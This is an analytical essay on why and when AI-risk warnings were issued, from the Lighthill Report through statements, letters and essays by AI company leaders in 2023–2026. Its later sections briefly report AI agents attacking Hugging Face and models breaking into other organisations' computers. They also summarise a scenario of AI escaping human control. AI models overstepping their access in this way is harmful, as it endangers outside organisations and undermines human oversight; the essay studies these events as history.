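The first AI winter began with complaints that AI did too little. Britain's Science Research Council was worried about the field's results and possibly its cost, since the AI groups at Edinburgh and Sussex wanted expensive American computers. The council asked Lighthill, who worked outside AI, for an independent opinion. The *Lighthill Report* (1973) divided the field into industrial automation, computer models of the brain, and the building of robots and general problem-solvers, which researchers hoped would link the other two. Lighthill considered the first two areas worthwhile but the third disappointing. One of his main reasons was combinatorial explosion. The number of possibilities a program must search multiplies with each further step, so methods that solve toy problems fail on real ones.

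The council cut its support, and British AI shrank to a few universities. In the United States, ARPA also moved money away from open-ended AI research in the 1970s, partly because Congress had told it to fund work with a direct military use. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) describes Lighthill's independence as a matter of debate. In *What is science for?* (2020), the historian Jon Agar showed that the council had steered Lighthill beforehand, and traced the report's harshness to his lifelong belief that the best science stays close to practical problems. Although the report is not a warning in the sense used here, it shows that a funder's worries about cost can help produce criticism, so critics may appear to cause a funding cut that was already under consideration.

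Joseph Weizenbaum published *Computer Power and Human Reason* in 1976, in the middle of this slump. He was an MIT professor who had written ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. Users confided in it, and his secretary, who knew how it worked, asked him to leave the room while she used it. Some psychiatrists seriously proposed automated therapy. Weizenbaum argued that computers should not do certain jobs, such as a judge's or a therapist's, even if they became able to. He also feared that ARPA-funded speech-recognition research would let governments listen to telephone calls on a huge scale.

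Weizenbaum's book appeared just after the funding cuts, but he had set out much of its argument in *Science* in May 1972, before the council published Lighthill's report, drawing on a program that was already six years old. The Vietnam War had meanwhile turned many academics against military technology. Although AI was not in a boom, the book found a large audience at once and drew a hostile review from John McCarthy, who had given AI its name.

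### The boom of the 1980s

Funding for AI returned in the early 1980s. Japan started a national project to build intelligent computers, and companies bought expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. In 1983 DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, whose goals included a driverless military vehicle and a system to help commanders manage naval battles.

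Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that grew out of discussions at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, objected. In a 1984 assessment, three of its members, Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, warned that AI would be unreliable in situations its designers had not foreseen. They also feared that ever faster weapons would tempt governments to automate decisions about nuclear war. This report does not usually count complaints that AI works badly as warnings, but it includes this one because armed forces that trusted a faulty system could start a war by mistake.

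In June 1985 the software engineer David Parnas went further and resigned from a $1,000-a-day panel advising on computers for President Reagan's planned missile shield. He argued that people could not trust software they could not test under real conditions, and that AI would not solve the problem. Newspapers covered his resignation widely.

These warnings came soon after large increases in spending, as the money hypothesis predicts, but the speakers did not gain from the spending and were afraid of what it would buy. A chart plotting warnings and funding over time would look the same whether the speakers were motivated by gain or by fear.

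Other researchers worried about what the boom would do to the field itself. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a panel at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Drew McDermott of Yale described "deep unease" among researchers who had been in AI for more than about four years. He asked the audience to imagine that within five years the Strategic Computing Initiative, the Japanese project and all the startups had failed. He said some people were already calling this scenario an "AI winter".

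He was close to right. The market for Lisp machines, computers specially built to run AI programs, collapsed in 1987, and the Strategic Computing Initiative cancelled new spending on AI in 1988, according to the encyclopedia article *AI winter*. The panelists foresaw harm to AI researchers, so the panel doesn't count as a warning in the sense used here, but it shows that insiders will sometimes talk down a boom at its height. They also had a selfish reason to do so, because long-established academics would still need grants after the startups had gone. M. Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at *Science*, told the same panel that the public made almost no distinction between AI and computers in general, as reprinted in *Selected Quotes from "The Dark Ages of AI Panel Discussion"* (2019). Old newspaper cuttings and polls about fear of computers are therefore a poor guide to what people thought of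 AI.

### From the second winter to the financial crisis

By 1993 the expert-systems business was near its lowest point. In March of that year Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, told a NASA-sponsored symposium that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years and that the human era would end soon after. His paper, *The coming technological singularity*, drew on Good and on a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann that accelerating technology seemed to be approaching a "singularity". Vinge extrapolated mainly from computer hardware, which had kept improving through the AI winter, and did not rely on any recent result in AI. He had already published the idea in the magazine *Omni* in 1983, during the boom, and the downturn did not stop him from repeating it. Most people who know his argument encountered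 it years later.

Bill Joy's warning seems a clear example of one made at the top of a boom. Joy was chief scientist and a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In the April 2000 issue of *Wired*, he warned that intelligent robots, engineered organisms and self-copying nanotechnology could destroy humanity, and he asked scientists to give up the most dangerous research. The Nasdaq share index peaked on 10 March, and the *New York Times* reported on his article three days later.

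But Joy dated his alarm to a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil in the autumn of 1998, and investors in 2000 were excited about the internet and had only a minor interest in AI. The best-known recent advance in AI was the 1997 victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the world chess champion. The article also did not advertise anything that Sun sold. The boom more plausibly explains the size of Joy's audience, because newspapers then treated the opinions of technology executives as news. Joy could not have timed the article to the peak in share prices, because nobody knew in March that they had peaked.

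The Nasdaq fell by 78% between then and October 2002. In June 2001, well into the decline, Eliezer Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*, on how to build an AI whose goals would stay harmless as it grew more intelligent. Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, had co-founded the Singularity Institute the year before, originally to build superhuman AI as soon as possible. He became more pessimistic over the following years. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Pueyo (2018) credits the 2001 work with the division between friendly and hostile superintelligence that later writers adopted.

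The Singularity Institute argued that a machine could be dangerous without hating anyone, because an indifferent machine might use the scarce resources humans need to survive for something else. The institute said it did not know when this might happen, and it cited no new system as a reason for alarm. It depended on donations, which gave it a small financial stake in being persuasive, but it was raising money in a bad year for technology. At about the same time, the philosopher Nick Bostrom was writing about "existential risks" from machine intelligence and nanotechnology, as *The Misfit Prodigy* recounts. Neither had many readers outside a few mailing lists and journals. Both seem to have reached their conclusions by reasoning about what a superhuman machine would do. None of the four hypotheses describes this way of reaching a conclusion very well, although the attention hypothesis allows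 for it.

Mainstream researchers took up the subject during the financial crisis and mostly played it down. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of AAAI, set up a panel on AI's long-term future in 2008, and it met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. The *New York Times* covered it that July under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". In its interim report, published in August, the panel was sceptical of an intelligence explosion and of large-scale loss of control, though it recommended more research on keeping the behaviour of complex systems predictable. The episode would count as a warning if coded from the headline, although the report was closer to reassurance.

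Experienced researchers could also be badly wrong about how much progress was coming. In May 2011, the year before deep learning's breakthrough, MIT Technology Review's *Unthinking Machines* reported that Minsky and other leading figures had lamented how little AI had advanced in recent decades.

### Deep learning

Deep learning is a way of training neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. In 2012 such a network, later known as AlexNet, had an error rate of about 15% on the ImageNet test, compared with 26% for the next best entry. In January 2014 Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind, reportedly for at least $400 million, and agreed to set up an AI ethics board. Corporate investment in AI rose by about three-quarters between 2013 and 2015.

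Three prominent warnings followed within a year of the purchase. In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and two other physicists wrote in the *Independent* that success in creating AI might be the last event in human history unless people learned to avoid the risks. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in July. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new charity, published an open letter asking for research on making AI safe and beneficial. Thousands signed it, including DeepMind's founders, and Elon Musk gave $10 million for the research.

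Both technical progress and investment had just risen, so the dates fit both the technology hypothesis and the money hypothesis. The *Independent* article is more helpful because it gives both as reasons. It cites driverless cars and a computer's victory on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and describes an arms race fuelled by unprecedented investment. It treats investment as dangerous because money would speed up the technology, as the critics of the Strategic Computing Initiative had argued. The article opens with *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about AI then in cinemas, and the film's release probably determined the month the article appeared.

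Bostrom had been writing on the subject for more than a decade, so the boom cannot explain his views, although it may have helped sell his book. AI experts as a whole did not think superhuman machines were imminent. In a 2012–13 survey that Pueyo cites, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040. Hawking, the best-known of the speakers, had never worked on AI.

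The conflicts of interest were new, since DeepMind's founders now worked for Google and Musk had invested in DeepMind before the sale. But the letter was so mild, with no request for a pause or regulation, that an AI company could sign it without giving anything up. Signing it is therefore weak evidence of either sacrifice or self-interest.

Warnings then became more frequent, partly because some people's jobs now included writing them. An open letter in July 2015 opposed autonomous weapons, and in February 2018 26 authors published a long report on how criminals and governments might misuse AI. A year later, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse. New charities and corporate safety teams paid for much of this work, so a count of warnings after 2015 partly reflects hiring.

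*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, published in March 2021, was about harms that its authors saw as already present. The lead authors were Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team until December 2020. They warned that ever larger language models used a great deal of energy, absorbed prejudice from the internet and produced fluent text that readers would mistake for understanding. They were responding to recent progress. GPT-3, more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, had appeared in May 2020, and they submitted the paper that autumn. Corporate investment in AI also rose steeply that year. Google managers asked for the paper to be withdrawn or for Google employees' names to be removed from it, and Gebru's departure in the ensuing dispute made headlines months before the paper was published. Gebru said Google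 had fired her, while Google said she had resigned.

### Who was heard, and when

The table classifies each case by how much money was available at the time. Joy's is the hardest to classify because the boom of 2000 was in internet companies.

| Date | Warning | Phase | Latest relevant technical result | When widely heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Turing's radio talks | Between | Ferranti Mark 1 computer | Later |
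| 1959–60 | Wiener's lecture and article | Between | Samuel's draughts program | At once |
| 1965 | Good's intelligence explosion | Boom | Perceptron | Later |
| 1976 | Weizenbaum's book | Bust | ELIZA, ten years old | At once |
| 1984–85 | Objections to military AI | Boom | Expert systems | At once |
| 1984 | AAAI panel on a funding collapse | Boom | Expert systems | Later |
| 1993 | Vinge's singularity paper | Bust | None in AI; faster hardware | Later |
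| 2000 | Joy's *Wired* article | Boom | Deep Blue | At once |
| 2001 | Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* | Bust | None | Later |
| 2008–09 | AAAI panel on AI's future | Between | Driverless cars in DARPA's road races | Briefly, in 2009 |
| 2014–15 | Hawking and Russell, Bostrom, the open letter | Boom | AlexNet | At once |
| 2021 | *Stochastic Parrots* | Boom | GPT-3 | At once |

Excluding the two AAAI panels, one of which worried about the field's own future while the other mostly reassured, leaves ten warnings. Five came in booms and five did not, so warnings did not stop when money was short. Four of the boom-time warnings immediately reached a wide audience, compared with two of the others. The attention hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the sample is very small. If timing had no effect on audience, boom-time warnings would still do at least this well about 26% of the time (in 66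 of the 252 ways to choose which five warnings fell in booms). Reclassifying Joy's article as "between" raises the figure to 45%.

The list is also too short to show the rate of warnings per researcher, and the field grew enormously between 1951 and 2021. A strict reading of "researcher" would also exclude Joy, Vinge and Parnas. The warnings from quiet years are still informative as individual cases. Turing, Vinge and Yudkowsky all warned when there had been no recent AI advance and there was little money in the field, which neither the technology hypothesis nor the money hypothesis would predict.

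None of the ten warnings came from the head of an AI company preparing to sell its shares, so commercial motives are unlikely for most of them. This is little evidence about the motives behind warnings in the 2020s, because hardly any such companies existed before 2014 and nobody could have warned for that reason.

### Chauvet's 30-year cycle

Chauvet proposes a mechanism for the 30-year cycle of success and critique. Early successes lead AI researchers to make large claims, which philosophers and psychologists attack. A winter generally follows. During the winter, small groups keep making theoretical advances and computers get faster, and together these produce the next successes. Part of this fits the record. Neural-network researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton kept working through the lean years, and their work was popular again by the late 1980s.

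In the second round, the two critiques that Chauvet calls the most devastating cannot have started the winter, because both appeared in 1988, the year after the market for Lisp machines collapsed. One was by Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, and the other by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. Both were largely about whether computer models explained human thought, which mattered much less to the customers who had stopped buying the machines.

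Three peaks give only two gaps to compare. If there were no cycle and the second gap were equally likely to be any whole number of years from 10 to 50, it would fall within two years of 30 about 12% of the time, even if Chauvet had no freedom in choosing the dates. The paper is also dated October 2018, when nobody could have known that 2018 would be a peak.

The cycle describes critics who thought AI was overrated, but most people who gave warnings thought others underrated it. Dreyfus, who held the first view, and Wiener, who held the second, wrote within a few years of each other. Chauvet notes that by 2018 the argument was moving towards ethics and social effects, so the two groups may have begun to overlap.

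Even so, the ten warnings do not follow the cycle. On average, they fall 6.9 years from the nearest peak (1958, 1988 or 2018), while dates picked at random from a 30-year cycle would average 7.5 years. Where the table gives a range, this calculation uses the first year, except for Wiener, where it uses 1960, the year of his article.

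## Warnings from 2023 to 2026

Before 2023, hardly anyone who warned about AI also sold it. Since then, the heads of the leading AI companies have signed or written some of the best-known warnings, so there are now cases that could support the money hypothesis. Employees, former employees and outsiders have also given warnings, and each group has different things to gain and lose.

### Two statements in 2023

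OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. In a letter dated 22 March, which newspapers reported about a week later, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. Most of the prominent signatories worked outside the AI laboratories, including Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning.

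The timing fits the technology hypothesis, at least for outsiders, who had only just seen the model. OpenAI's staff had finished training it in August 2022 and had raised no comparable public alarm. Elon Musk, the best-known signatory, may have had another reason to sign, because he had registered a new AI company, X.AI, on 9 March and a pause would have given it time to catch up.

The letter also came during an investment boom if only generative AI is counted, but during a slump if all private investment in AI is included. Microsoft had agreed in January to invest a reported $10 billion in OpenAI, and investment in generative AI rose about eightfold in 2023. Total private investment in AI fell that year for the second year running.

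On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, who had announced his departure from Google that month, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

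The company heads had not signed a statement that would have stopped their work, but two months later they signed one that committed them to nothing. This fits Amodei's later explanation that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little, but it also fits a wish to look responsible without giving anything up. Anthropic had announced a $450 million funding round on 23 May, a week before the second statement, and the money hypothesis predicts that order. The technology and attention hypotheses fit about as well, because GPT-4 was still the newest model of its class and two months of news coverage had made the subject respectable.

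### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former AI company employees published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the dangers of AI included human extinction and that confidentiality agreements silenced the people who knew most about these dangers. They asked companies to let staff criticise them, and not to punish anyone who disclosed confidential information about risks after internal channels had failed. Seven signatories had left OpenAI, four still worked there and signed anonymously, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind.

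The letter came after journalists revealed in mid-May that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the letter, had refused and expected to lose most of his family's wealth, although OpenAI later dropped the threat. Neither OpenAI's release of GPT-4o three weeks before the letter nor the $6 billion that Musk's company, by then called xAI, raised on 26 May seems to have prompted it.

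None of the four hypotheses explains this date well, but money mattered because it had been keeping people quiet. Nobody can count the warnings that such agreements prevented before May 2024, so the early figures in any series of employees' warnings are probably too low.

### The investment surge of 2025

On 21 January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. Private investment in AI more than doubled that year, but prominent open letters became rarer, which suggests that warnings don't simply follow money. A financial plan did directly prompt one of the few prominent letters that appeared. In April, former OpenAI employees and others asked two state attorneys general to stop the company from escaping the control of its nonprofit parent.

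Individuals kept warning about AI. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and then escapes human control. Amodei predicted that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. He told Big Technology in an interview for *The Making Of Dario Amodei* that he wanted to say such things "more forcefully, more publicly" as powerful systems came closer. His explanation matches the technology hypothesis, but Anthropic's annualised revenue had also tripled between March and July, from $1.4 billion to nearly $4.5 billion.

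The audience for warnings had changed more than the people giving them, and many politicians now talked mainly about AI's economic promise. This fits poorly with the attention hypothesis, that the public listens to warnings during booms, because 2025 was the largest boom yet and risk was out of favour for much of it.

Collective warnings resumed on 22 September 2025, when more than 200 prominent people asked governments to agree on limits that AI must never cross. On 22 October the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist. The heads of the leading AI companies again did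 not sign.

No single advance explains the October date. OpenAI had released GPT-5 on 7 August, and many users found it less impressive than expected. Earlier in October, OpenAI employees had sold shares at a $500 billion valuation. But like the critics of the Strategic Computing Initiative in the 1980s, the signatories mostly had nothing to gain from the spending on AI and objected to what it was meant to produce.

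### January to August 2026

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei wrote that worry about AI had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and that by 2025 and 2026 AI's opportunities were driving political decisions. He regretted this change because the danger did not depend on what was fashionable and was considerably closer than in 2023.

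If he was right, attention and danger had moved in opposite directions, and he was warning when few politicians wanted to listen, which counts against the attention hypothesis. The money hypothesis fits this case better than any earlier one. Newspapers had reported in early January that Anthropic was seeking new capital, and on 12 February, 17 days after the essay, the company announced that it had raised $30 billion. Quartz wrote that the essay read partly as a "positioning statement". The order of events also fits the advertising hypothesis, although investors had probably agreed much of the deal before they could read the essay.

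In June he published another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He pointed out that in four years AI had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The Decoder noted that the essay came out in the same week as Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, and shortly after the company filed confidentially for its share listing. Because these events were so close together, the essay's timing doesn't show whether technology or money prompted it.

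The phrase "pace the frontier" came from employees before Amodei used it. In July more than 1,300 people working at AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Also in July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Altman called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said that companies might have to pace development, according to the same Axios article.

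Two years earlier, only five current employees had signed the right-to-warn letter, four of them anonymously. The companies had grown since then, but not nearly enough to explain an increase from five to more than 1,300. The July petition was also easier to sign, since it addressed the government and did not accuse any employer. Even so, it is the best evidence from these years that concern had risen among the people building AI. Many of them presumably held shares that a slowdown could make less valuable.

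### September 2026

By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Sharma's *From AI race to AI brakes* (2026) reports that Jon Benton left Anthropic around the end of August and accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety". On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published *An Alien Mind*. He wrote that OpenAI's internal results had made him more confident that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. His essay fits the technology hypothesis, but a series of public releases could not show this because outsiders had not seen the results.

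Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September 2026. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. He wrote that both companies were racing to build AI that improves itself, and he denied that his fears were a "marketing stunt".

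Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematics graduate, had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays reporting from the *Wall Street Journal*. He still thought Anthropic's efforts were sincere, but he had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI more capable than people unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down.

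His timing fits the technology hypothesis, because the summer's attacks were recent and he feared that events could be out of control by the end of 2027. A financial motive is hard to reconcile with his leaving shortly before a listing that would make many of his colleagues rich, though his own stake is unknown. The listing may still have enlarged his audience, because newspapers were already following Anthropic closely.

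The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems act as people intend) at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. The Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* reported that he was giving a personal view and later said the risk from existing models was low. Coxon's resignation probably explains why Hubinger spoke on the 9th, but not why he was worried, since people rarely form a ten-year estimate overnight. A simple count would include two warnings in two days, although the second was largely a response to the first.

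Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. New York time on Saturday 12 September. Musk endorsed it an hour later, Altman at 12:30 p.m. and Hassabis at 7 p.m.

In response to AI's growing part in its own development and to the Hugging Face attack, Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company lets independent evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
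2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China, and work out how to verify it.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Amodei said explicitly that he did not want to halt training, and he thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger.

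The essay appeared 53 days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, 17 days after METR published its investigation and four days after Coxon resigned. It runs to 3,800 words and includes a new company commitment, so it probably took longer than four days to prepare. Altman said OpenAI had been discussing the same subject for weeks. The technical events are therefore a reasonable explanation for the essay's content, though Coxon's resignation may have determined which week it was published. The timing is also consistent with the planned listing, but any week between June and November would have been too.

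The endorsements committed their authors to very little. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but promised nothing. He had not joined the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown in 2026. Anthropic had also agreed to pay his company, now SpaceXAI, up to $120.5 billion for computing capacity, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

Altman went furthest, promising to admit independent evaluators on the same terms. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, OpenAI had already paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for just over two weeks, and its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold. On 13 September Altman added that companies need not wait for legislation or for the exemption from competition law that Amodei had asked for. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details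 needed work, and pointed to his own July proposal for an industry standards body. None of them said how much slower progress should be, or who would decide whether it had slowed.

Altman's decision not to list OpenAI in 2026 became public that day and looks like part of the same response, but he had given the interview on Friday 11 September, before the essay came out. The two chief executives may have reacted separately to the same events, or one may have known the other's plans.

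### The prospectus, the protest and the listing

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after the essay. By the end of the month, a draft of the company's prospectus was circulating among investors, with 80 of its 261 pages (31%) on possible risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The public version of 26 October had 93 pages on risks out of 335 (28%), according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The draft already contained the phrase "existential risks", so a dataset that dates this warning to 26 October places it at least 26 days too late.

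The listing determined when the prospectus came out. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz found that Anthropic was playing down the danger when addressing investors and treating recursive self-improvement as central to its business plan. He also read the filing to mean that Anthropic would admit evaluators but would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. On his reading, the company gave a milder warning when it was selling shares than its chief executive had given six weeks earlier, whereas the advertising hypothesis predicts a stronger one.

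CAIS published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on Wednesday 18 November, the day Anthropic fixed its share price and the day before trading began. The organisers say they acted "in light of its public offering". The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, using its reputation for safety to court investors, weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for rules that suit it. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Three and a half years earlier, Amodei had signed CAIS's statement on extinction.

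About 90 people are on the published list, and they disagree about whether AI is dangerous at all. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, said the coalition disagrees "on almost everything" (Constantin, 2026, *'Not a safe AI company'*). Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the later name of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute), thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone. The psychologist Steven Pinker has long dismissed such fears. Guillaume Verdon founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Other signatories include the AI pioneer Judea Pearl, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked.

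This makes the statement hard to classify. It describes a serious danger, but many signatories were objecting to one company's power or honesty, so their signatures do not show that they expect a catastrophe. The statement followed investment as closely as any warning in this history, although most signatories were academics and campaigners with no evident stake in the outcome. A few ran AI companies of their own and might have benefited from a weaker Anthropic.

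Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November and closed 17% above the offer price, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic-IPO* (2026).

### The second essay

Eleven days later, on 30 November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out five principles for legislation, including mandatory testing and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. More than 100 technical staff were moving from capabilities work to projects such as alignment.

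Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he was prepared to extend it. Some evidence still supports the technology hypothesis. A few weeks earlier, METR had reported that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, largely with the help of AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Hours after the essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence might surpass people, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

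Anthropic may also have made the decision well before announcing it. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that the October prospectus already mentioned a recent decision to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month. If this was the same delay, Anthropic decided on it before the listing, disclosed it among the risks to investors, and presented it as a safety measure five weeks later. The critic regards this as telling two audiences different things. Anthropic may instead have waited because US securities law restricts how companies can promote themselves while they are selling shares. Under either explanation, the dates of the decision and the publicity support different hypotheses, because only the publicity came after Anthropic had raised the money.

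### Who spoke first

The table gives the nearest notable technical event before each warning and a large financing close to it.

| Warning | Speakers | Technical event | Financing | Timing fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 22 March 2023 | Mostly outsiders | GPT-4, 8 days before | Microsoft and OpenAI, 58 days before | Technology |
| Extinction statement, 30 May 2023 | Chiefs and outsiders | Google's PaLM 2, 20 days before | Anthropic, 7 days before | Technology, money, attention |
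| Right-to-warn letter, 4 June 2024 | Leavers and employees | GPT-4o, 22 days before | xAI, 9 days before | None well |
| Superintelligence statement, 22 October 2025 | Mostly outsiders | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 23 days before | OpenAI share sale, 20 days before | Technology and money, weakly |
| *The Adolescence of Technology*, 26 January 2026 | Chief | Claude Opus 4.5, 63 days before | Anthropic, 17 days after | Money, advertising |
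| Pacing petition, July 2026 | Employees | Hugging Face attack, same month | Anthropic's draft filing, the month before | Technology |
| Coxon's resignation, 8 September 2026 | Leaver | METR's investigation, 13 days before | Anthropic listing, 72 days after | Technology |
| First pacing essay, 12 September 2026 | Chief | METR's investigation, 17 days before | Anthropic listing, 68 days after | Technology, money, advertising |
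| *The MisAnthropic Statement*, 18 November 2026 | Outsiders | Claude Fable 5.2, 9 days before | Anthropic listing, 1 day after | Money, as a trigger |
| Second pacing essay, 30 November 2026 | Chief | Claude Fable 5.2, 21 days before | Anthropic listing, 11 days before | Technology, money |

A short gap between a warning and a release or financing means little when both happen this often. If major releases and large financings each came independently and at random, on average once every 30 days, a randomly chosen date would have a release in the 30 days before it 63% of the time, and both a release and a financing 40% of the time. If each came twice as often, the chance of both would rise to 75%. For most warnings, then, critics can find a nearby financing that looks like a motive, and defenders can find a new model that looks like a reason for alarm.

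The order in which the groups spoke partly reversed between 2023 and 2026. In 2023, outsiders published the first major letter, and the company chiefs joined two months later with a milder statement. In 2026, employees organised the petition in July, former employees spoke out in late August and early September, and the chiefs followed within days. The large outside protest came in November and was aimed at one of those chiefs. Outsiders had never stopped warning, but the change in order matches who had access to the evidence. Anyone could try GPT-4 in March 2023. By the summer of 2026, the most worrying results were about AI speeding up research inside the companies, and employees saw them first.

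## How technical advances and incidents prompt warnings

Before a technical result leads to a warning, a researcher has to notice the result, revise a forecast, decide that speaking out is worth it, and find an occasion to do so. Each step takes time, so the warning can come long after the result. Researchers' own accounts show where the delays occur, although people may make their reasons sound neater in hindsight. Surveys are useful because they also reach researchers who never speak in public.

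### Hinton and Bengio in 2023

Geoffrey Hinton worked at Google, so he saw strong language models before most people did. He told *Wired* in May 2023 that he was shaken when one of them, PaLM, explained why a joke was funny. He had expected software to need something like the brain's complexity to reason this way, and PaLM was far simpler. He also came to think that digital networks had an advantage over brains, because copies of one network can learn from different data and share everything they learn. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did.

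Google had published PaLM's explanations of jokes in April 2022. Hinton's resignation became public about 13 months later, on 1 May 2023, only 48 days after the release of GPT-4. His change of mind seems to have started before that release, so matching his warning to the nearest big release would probably misidentify the cause. He said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google. He was also 75 and had been thinking of retiring. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) counts Hinton among the worried experts with no tie to a major AI company, but this was true only after he resigned.

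Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, had no such employer to consider. His delay came earlier, in revising his forecast. He had heard the arguments about catastrophic risk for years, and later wrote that wanting to feel good about his own research had made them easier to ignore. ChatGPT changed his mind. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he said in a TED talk that researchers had expected such AI to be decades or even centuries away, and that it might now arrive within a few years. In 2023 he estimated that superhuman AI was 5 to 20 years away. He signed the pause letter less than four months after ChatGPT's release.

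Both men mainly changed their minds about when such machines would arrive. The argument that a machine smarter than its makers could be dangerous dated back to Turing's radio talks, and neither man needed a new model to learn of it. An impressive model can therefore prompt a warning even if it has done nothing harmful.

### Why people signed the pause letter

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec asked early signatories of the March 2023 letter why they had signed. The two MIT students emailed 143 people, received 37 replies and interviewed 21 of them. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most did not share the fear of an apocalypse expressed in the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory had not read the whole letter.

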